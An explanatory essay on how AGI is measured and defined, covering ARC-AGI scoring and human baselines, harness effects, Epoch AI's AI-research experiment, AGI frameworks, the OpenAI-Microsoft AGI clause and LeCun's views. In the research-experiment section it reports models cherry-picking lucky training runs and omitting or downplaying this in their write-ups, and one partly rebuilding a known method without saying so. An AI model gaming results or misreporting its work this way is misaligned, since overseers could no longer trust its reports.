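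The puzzles were much harder for machines. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entry scored 53.5% with a model that kept training during the test. Language models then had their first real success with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but its rules involve several steps or symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. People need about five minutes per puzzle. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% at the time, compared with an average of 60% for people, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *ARC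 Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

Some of this improvement may come from extensive training on similar puzzles, which Chollet warned can raise a model's score without making it better at solving new kinds of problem. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, even a secret one is hardly a new kind of problem. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and didn't mention the test's name or any colours. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses. Its training data almost certainly included ARC puzzles, though this doesn't show how much they helped.

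### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns. A short prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning means or what the keys do. The player has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

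The first level of each game is an easy tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new complications. In one maze-like game, for example, the player also has to deal with guards and moving patrols. The designers rejected levels that random moves could solve more than once in 10,000 tries. They also treated two games as too similar if one short program could solve both.

ARC Prize has made 25 of the games public and keeps the other 110 private. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and uses the other 55 for its competition.

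The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people. For each level it is

*S* = (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the model's number of actions, and a level can count for at most 115%. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. The score for a game also can't exceed the weight of the levels completed.

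Because the ratio is squared, wasted moves lower the score sharply. A model that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25% on the game. A model that matches people on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth scores 67%. ARC Prize chose this rule to penalise systems that try everything until something works. But only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour before each one without lowering its score.

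### Which people set the baseline

*ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve 100% of the games, but no single person solved them all. ARC Prize tested 450–500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt of about 20 minutes at each game. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified for the test if at least two of them finished it.

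The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so people who gave up don't affect it. If an even number of people completed the level, ARC Prize takes the higher of the two middle values. Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 40, 50, 60 and 90 actions. The baseline is then 60, and a model that takes 60 actions scores 100%. But the ten people average only 37%, because six score zero.

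ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it switched to the median because one lucky choice early in a level could give a player an unbeatable action count. It also records the best first attempt at each level. The sum of these records over a whole game is the total for an imaginary expert, since different people may hold the records for different levels.

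The earlier versions of the test used different groups of people. For ARC-AGI-1, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives scores for only two people, 97% and 98%. More than 400 untrained people took part in testing ARC-AGI-2, but the post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that it is unclear which puzzles their 60% average covers. It adds that another description seems to call them STEM professionals, which would make them unrepresentative of the general public.

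| Test | People tested | What a score of 100% means | Scores of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two | Every puzzle solved | 97% and 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | More than 400 | Every puzzle solved, as at least two people managed for each | 60% on average |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 450–500, about ten per game | Every level completed, in about as many actions as the median person who completed it | 48% on average (estimate) |

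The 48% in the table comes from OpenAI, not ARC Prize. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026), by OpenAI employees Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The article doesn't show the calculation, and OpenAI benefits if the human score is low.

The 48% figure is still plausible. ARC Prize has published 342 human attempts at the 25 public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. Most of those who failed would still get some credit for the levels they completed. But the 48% probably describes paid volunteers in San Francisco playing the easier, public games, and the average person in the world might well do worse.

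The forum writer momom2 complains that this scoring puts humans at 100% by definition and hides superhuman performance, so the result shows little more than whether a model matches the best human. The first two criticisms are largely right. The third is exaggerated, at least now that the baseline is a median, because a model that takes 20% more actions than the baseline still scores 69%.

### From under 1% to 100%

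When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The table shows how later models scored on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The standard harness is ARC Prize's own and is the same for every company's models. The adapted harness uses features that the model's developer designed for that model.

| When | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
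|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The November scores on the standard harness also come from Mowshowitz, who gives Claude's score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on that harness, though GPT-6.2 Astra has the only perfect score on either harness.

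On the adapted harness and at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Without the cap on scores, a level completed in half the human number of actions would score 400%. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after models could finish the games. It now finds that a leading model usually needs about as few moves as people do once it has worked out a game's rules.

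ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra kept track of a game in a shorthand it had developed. One line, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", is a plan to change two coloured mechanisms in order. These notes are some evidence that the model had worked out the rules of the game rather than finding the right moves by chance.

### What the harness changes

The gap between GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% comes mainly from what the model can remember. OpenAI explained the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. After each move, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning, keeping only a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most about 42 grids. People need about 50 actions for a single level of one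 of the public games.

OpenAI changed two settings to keep GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning from move to move and to summarise old messages instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize used a plain harness because, as *ARC-AGI-3* argues, a harness can contain its designer's solution to the games, so the score partly measures human intelligence. A harness from Duke University, designed around a few public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. But OpenAI uses its settings in its ordinary products and didn't make them for these games, so they contain no information about how to play.

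In September ARC Prize began to report results from both harnesses. According to its testing policy, the standard harness shows how models compare when each must decide what to write down for later. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapted harness shows what a model can do when it manages its memory as its developer intended.

The standard harness may not be neutral even for comparing models with each other. Developers train models to rely on particular kinds of memory, so the same restriction can hurt one company's models more than another's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute in July over whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of interface that lacked such memory features.

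On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score varied widely with its reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts. On the adapted harness, the setting hardly mattered:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the effort set to "none", the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve, but its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. This suggests that much of the gain came from a better record of the game.

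*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend on perception rather than planning, because models receive the picture as a grid of numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* rejects this explanation because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the Duke harness while receiving the same number grids. But that harness let the model write programs to process what it had seen, which could have made up for poor perception.

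### Is the adapted run fair to people?

The adapted harness allows a fairer comparison with people than the standard one. The people in San Francisco could remember what they had tried and why, while the standard harness puts models in roughly the position of a person who forgets every thought after each key press. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own programs. The people had no such tools, so ARC Prize rightly treats that result as the combined performance of a model and its software.

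People and the model still played under different conditions. People were paid to finish games, not to save moves, and they had a time limit, so it made sense for them to press a few keys to see what happened. The model had no limit on how long it could think before each move. With no time limit and a bonus for efficiency, people would probably have used fewer moves. This weakens the claim that GPT-6 Astra learns twice as efficiently as people, but not the finding that it can finish almost every game.

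The model's run on the adapted harness cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game before bonuses.

On the standard harness, whether GPT-6 Astra reaches human level depends on which people it is compared with. Its score of 62.7% is well below that of the median person who completed each level. But it is above OpenAI's figure of 48% for the average tester, even though Astra played the private games, which are harder. If the average tester would do no better on those games, GPT-6 Astra outscored the average tester on both harnesses.

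### What a full score shows

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It regarded the gap between people and models on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that AGI hadn't arrived. Closing the gap doesn't prove the opposite, because a system could learn these games as fast as people and still be slow to learn other things. ARC Prize says it made clear from the start that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. Its reasons are that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. (OpenAI nevertheless used the score to announce an "AGI era", as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports.)

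The full score is still strong evidence of a real ability. The private games have unfamiliar rules and leave the player to discover the goal, so a model can't win by reciting answers. The main doubt is whether developers have trained models on large numbers of similar games. ARC Prize's competition shows how well a specially prepared system can do. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% in December with a system built for these games. It ran offline, under rules that allow one graphics processor and nine hours. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly less on the standard harness, though on a different set of private games. The Tufa Labs result doesn't show greater general intelligence, because a high score is evidence of general ability only if the system had no special preparation.

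Learning within one game is also different from improving over many attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggled in a July test that used a complex board game to see whether they learn from experience. The result predates GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better.

### Inventing a training method

A research problem can be new in a more demanding way, because a solution may not exist and a promising idea can take days to test. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment on whether models can invent a useful method for training other models. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 finished training too early to have seen the paper about it.

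Each model received 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of running one graphics processor for 3,000 hours, and had no internet access. It had to develop a new method that would beat a strong existing one, which meant coming up with ideas, writing the code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Epoch AI then compared the model's improvement over the existing method with that of the human invention.

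GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, which was a lot, and excluding changes that broke the task's rules. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Epoch AI put Fable 5's gain at 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also made their results look better than they were. Both repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest scores, and Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. A company that used such a model for research would have to check every result.

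The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so they no longer had to invent the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. The low scores therefore reflect difficulty carrying out a known idea as well as a lack of new ones.

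Other tests of research have had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the agents' answers. The agents dropped good ideas after weak tests, and responded to criticism by adding caveats rather than changing direction. Both agents stopped before spending half of their budget for model use. However, the researchers knew that a machine had written the answers, and may have preferred their own approach.

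Newer models have improved, but unevenly. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, tested 13 models on 45 AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model run faster. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap between a working starting point and the best possible score. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier, closed 24.9%. On tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, no model averaged more than 6.2%. The best possible score may be out of reach for anyone, so a score of 29.7% doesn't mean the model is 29.7% as good as a researcher.

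Models can still produce new results. GPT-5.6 Sol, which managed 15% in Epoch AI's experiment, had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The difference may be partly due to how quickly a model can find out that it is wrong. A mathematician can check each step of a proof, and ARC-AGI-3 shows the effect of every move at once, but a training experiment takes hours, and a good result may be luck. On this view, models handle unfamiliar problems well when feedback is quick and clear, and less well when they have to judge for themselves whether an idea is worth pursuing.

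The human baselines also differ. ARC-AGI-3 compares models with members of the public who completed a level on their first attempt. Epoch AI compared models with one successful invention by specialists, and most research ideas never lead to a published success. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also fall far short of that invention. Epoch AI could test this by giving several human teams the same task, starting code and budget.

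## What bar do definitions of AGI set, and would a person pass it?

ARC Prize's bar for AGI is learning as efficiently as people do. The website *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* requires only the level of an average (median) human. Suleyman and Bhaskar (2023), quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), require AGI to perform all human cognitive skills better than "the smartest humans".

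Even with a simple bar such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", someone still has to choose the humans, the tasks and the conditions, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out. They also have to choose how to combine results from different tasks into one answer, and that choice can matter as much as the others.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems on performance, which is how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which they reach a given level of performance. A "Competent" system is at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes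 a version of the scale that lists the chess computer Deep Blue as Virtuoso but narrow.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises a framework in which a system must reach the 50th percentile on most tasks to count as "Competent AGI". These include metacognitive tasks, such as judging how confident to be in an answer, but physical tasks are optional. The framework placed the chatbots of 2024 one level lower, at "Emerging AGI". Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that the framework's 2025 update left current systems at that level.

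The comparison with skilled adults makes this bar much higher than "50th percentile" suggests. If "skilled" means trained in the task, the comparison group changes with every task. A typical translator matches the median translator at translation, but probably not the median accountant at accounting or the median programmer at programming. No one could match the median trained person on most tasks, so no individual would be "Competent" by this standard. Todd defends the comparison by arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random.

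Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the framework for labelling every system either narrow or general, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A system that is competent at 3% of tasks therefore gets the same label as one competent at 40%. They propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of factor analysis. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. Anyone can grade a model by giving it the kinds of task the paper describes.

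| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

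GPT-5's scores are uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. In a memory task, the model might have to summarise the end of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. Very long inputs often compensate for this weakness, and web searches compensate for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the missing ability. Burnell and colleagues, who favour testing the whole system, might give a model more credit for looking up yesterday's notes.

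The scores are now old, as Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Newer models have almost solved ARC-AGI-2, which tests the kind of reasoning on which GPT-5 lost points. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, gives a 50% chance that a model will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, in a note on Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*.

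Many well-educated adults would also fall short of 100%. The sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the value of *k* for which the integral of *kxe*<sup>−2*x*</sup> from zero to infinity equals 1. Someone with a history degree might get only the Guardian Council question right. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the areas tested, which is a higher bar than a college degree. They don't report scores for a sample of people, so the share of adults who would pass is unknown.

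### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework would provide such a sample, of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Speed isn't one of the ten because it depends partly on hardware, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the marks.

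The framework sets no pass mark for AGI, but Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. This implies that one weakness is enough to fail. For the top of the scale, they considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty. They used the 99th percentile as their example instead because it is hard to estimate the uncertainty of a maximum.

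Burnell and colleagues launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas where the available tests have the largest gaps.

### How the result depends on the combining rule

Suppose that a system has the following invented profile:

| Faculty | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Generation | 98 |
| Reasoning | 95 |
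| Problem solving | 92 |
| Memory | 85 |
| Social cognition | 75 |
| Attention | 70 |
| Executive functions | 60 |
| Perception | 40 |
| Metacognition | 30 |
| Learning | 10 |

The jagged system's mean percentile of 65.5 makes it seem well above human level, but its minimum of 10 makes it seem far below. It is above the median on seven of the ten faculties, so it meets a rule that requires "most" of them and fails one that requires all. A second system at the 55th percentile on every faculty would have a mean of 55, a minimum of 55 and all ten faculties above the median. The jagged system is better by mean, and the even one is better by minimum and by number of faculties above the median.

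The mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses. This is reasonable for exam subjects, but excellent reasoning may not help an assistant that can't learn how its user likes things done. Hendrycks and colleagues use a mean for their total score but warn that a model could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

The minimum avoids the problem by counting only the weakest ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes such a rule. An agent reaches a level only if every family of abilities meets its threshold, and within each family the agent's worst result counts. The drawback is that a developer could greatly improve nine abilities without changing the score. Counting the faculties above the median has another weakness, because it treats the 49th percentile the same as the 1st.

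Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts the mean and the minimum on a single scale:

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>)/*n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub> are the scores in the *n* domains, and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. Lower values of *p* give more influence to the weak domains, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the minimum. Fourati applied the formula to the scores from *A Definition of AGI*, using an earlier version in which GPT-5 had 58%:

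| Combining rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

The same GPT-5 results therefore give scores from 0% to 58%. Fourati recommends the average in the last row as a compromise, and notes in support that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test the long-term memory that lowers GPT-5's score.

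The 16% is also sensitive to how zeros are handled. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make the result zero. To prevent this, Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. Using a thousandth instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 31%. The average in the last row also depends on this choice.

Strict rules also exaggerate small improvements to a very weak ability. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its ordinary mean would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

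### How many people would pass?

Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty, but the share above it on all ten depends on how strongly the faculties are correlated. The estimates below come from a simple model of the population, not from any of the papers.

If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be (1/2)<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024, or about one person in 1,000. But people's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5. A person's score on faculty *i*, measured from the median, can then take the form

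*X*<sub>*i*</sub> = *a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*

where *b* is common to all ten scores and each *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is specific to one faculty. These 11 numbers are independent draws from the same bell curve. Half of the variance in each score comes from *b*, so any two scores correlate at 0.5.

The person is above the median on every faculty only if *b* is smaller than all ten of the other numbers. Each of the 11 numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1 in 11, or about 9%. With correlations of 0.45, the probability would be about 1 in 13.

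The same model gives the share of people who would pass other bars:

| Bar | People, if faculties are unrelated | People, if correlations are 0.5 | The invented jagged system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean percentile of at least 50 | 50% | 50% | Passes |
| At least the 5th percentile on all ten | 60% | 75% | Passes |
| Above the median on at least seven | 17% | 36% | Passes |
| Above the median on all ten | 0.1% | 9% | Fails |
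| At least the 99th percentile on all ten | Practically nobody | 0.001% | Fails |

These numbers are rough. Problem solving and social cognition draw on the other eight faculties, so the real correlations could be higher and more people could pass. Google DeepMind's plan would provide the data to check this, since researchers could score each person in the sample the same way as a model.

### Is a bar that most people fail unfair?

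A bar that ten out of 11 people fail seems a strange test of human-level intelligence. If "lagging behind humans" means being below the median, Burnell and colleagues' remark about generality would apply to most of the people whose scores were used to calculate that median. Someone with a below-average memory can still run a business by writing lists, and few people would say she lacks general intelligence.

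Generality still requires some minimum level in every faculty. A person at the 10th percentile for learning still learns the names of new colleagues and the way to a new office. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage is a different kind of weakness. A minimum at the 5th percentile on all ten faculties would separate these cases, because a system that can't retain anything new would fail. In the model above, a quarter of people would fail too, but this minimum is closer to the ordinary meaning of "general" than being above average at everything.

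A higher bar makes sense for testing whether one system could do the work of many people. A company that needs good planning and good social skills can hire two people, but a model that works alone needs both. Todd gives a related reason for setting the bar at human level. An AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool, while one that can do almost everything people can do could work independently and change the economy far more.

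Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is therefore a reasonable test for a system meant to work without human help, but it is misleading as a description of the average person, who would fail it.

### Economically valuable work

Some definitions are explicitly about replacing human work. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This presumably compares AI with the people who now do the work, on the abilities their jobs require. "Most" might refer to the number of jobs, the hours worked or the wages paid, and each would give a different threshold. Todd takes the definition to mean that employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job.

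No individual could meet the Charter's definition, since nobody is better than other workers at most kinds of work. Hendrycks and colleagues keep their own definition separate for this reason. They say theirs is about "human-level AI", and they call systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people "Replacement AI". A system could match a well-educated adult in all ten domains and still lack the specialist knowledge to replace a surgeon or a tax lawyer.

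The wording of an economic definition can greatly affect forecasts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites expert surveys whose median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047. Experts don't give even odds of the full automation of labour until 2116, 69 years later, although the two descriptions sound similar.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

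For several years, an economic definition of AGI also had legal force. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the clause changed. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, the companies agreed in 2023 that AGI would require systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum due to early investors.

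This test doesn't measure how broad a system's abilities are or how much it resembles a person. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A system that was good at only one very profitable task, such as designing drugs, could have met the condition, while a broadly capable assistant might have failed it if OpenAI had given it away.

In October 2025 the companies changed the process so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first, and it would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided. The announcement didn't name the experts or explain how they would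 recognise AGI.

The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which it will pay Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes from the new wording that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

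That September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to GPT-6 Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel under the October 2025 terms, but under the new terms it would not change what OpenAI owes Microsoft.

### General-purpose models in EU law

The European Union's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" by its breadth, without comparing it to people. According to *Recital 97*, such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act sets no percentile for "competently", whereas *Levels of AGI* sets one for its "Competent" level.

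In practice, the European Commission starts with the amount of computation a developer used to train the model. Its *General FAQ* gives an indicative threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models that can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. This is typical for a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A model above the threshold can fall outside the definition if it is too narrow, and one below it can qualify if it is general enough. The law firm Freshfields gives speech transcription and image upscaling as examples of models that are too narrow. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

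The low bar suits the purpose of the law. Other companies build general-purpose models into many products, so they need to know what the models can and can't do. The Act therefore requires developers to document their models, whether or not the models match a well-educated adult. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

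Stricter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk". For this category, the Act compares models with other models rather than with people. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer of a model above that threshold can ask for an exemption by arguing that it is weaker than the leading models, even if it outperforms most people.

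## Are people themselves general problem solvers?

In most definitions of AGI, people are the standard example of general intelligence, and the test is whether a machine can match them. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks human intelligence isn't general. If he is right, "human-level" and "general" can't mean the same thing, because a machine that matched people at everything they do would still not be general.

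### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's belief in their own generality is "simply an illusion". His main example was chess, at which he said "we suck". A brain doesn't have enough memory to explore the huge tree of possible moves, so computers play far better. But robots still can't do physical things that any cat can do.

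*Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun on the social network X in December 2025, and that Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. Hassabis wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that human brains and large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. Hassabis also drew the opposite lesson from chess to LeCun's, finding it amazing that people could invent the game, along with science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved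 for hunting and gathering.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, developed his view two months later. It discusses two common reasons for calling people general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of thing, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that people as a group can specialise in anything from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because each defines generality by what people do and then concludes that people are general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive. They think even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

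Whether chess reveals a gap in human ability depends on how difficulty is measured. Goldfeder and colleagues say that playing much better than Carlsen isn't difficult from a computational perspective. By that measure, people's abilities have large gaps, because they fail at something easy but manage things that are much harder to program, such as walking through a crowded room. If difficulty is measured by how many people succeed, chess at that level is extremely difficult, and failing at it isn't a gap. People therefore look more general when difficulty is measured by human success than when it is measured computationally.

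### The no-free-lunch theorem

The strongest mathematical support for LeCun's view is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search methods in 1997. According to the theorem, all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. A similar result holds for learning.

Suppose a lamp is either on or off each day. Someone watches it for three days and predicts its state on the fourth. One method predicts that the lamp will stay as it was on the third day, and another predicts that it will change. Each three-day history has two possible continuations, and each method gets exactly one of them right, so each method is right for 8 of the 16 possible four-day records. The same is true of a method that looks for elaborate patterns and of one that always answers "on".

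The tie depends on counting all 16 records equally. If the lamp has a 90% chance of staying as it was the day before, the first method is right 90% of the time and the second only 10%. A method succeeds when its assumptions fit the problems it is used on, and no assumption fits every possible problem.

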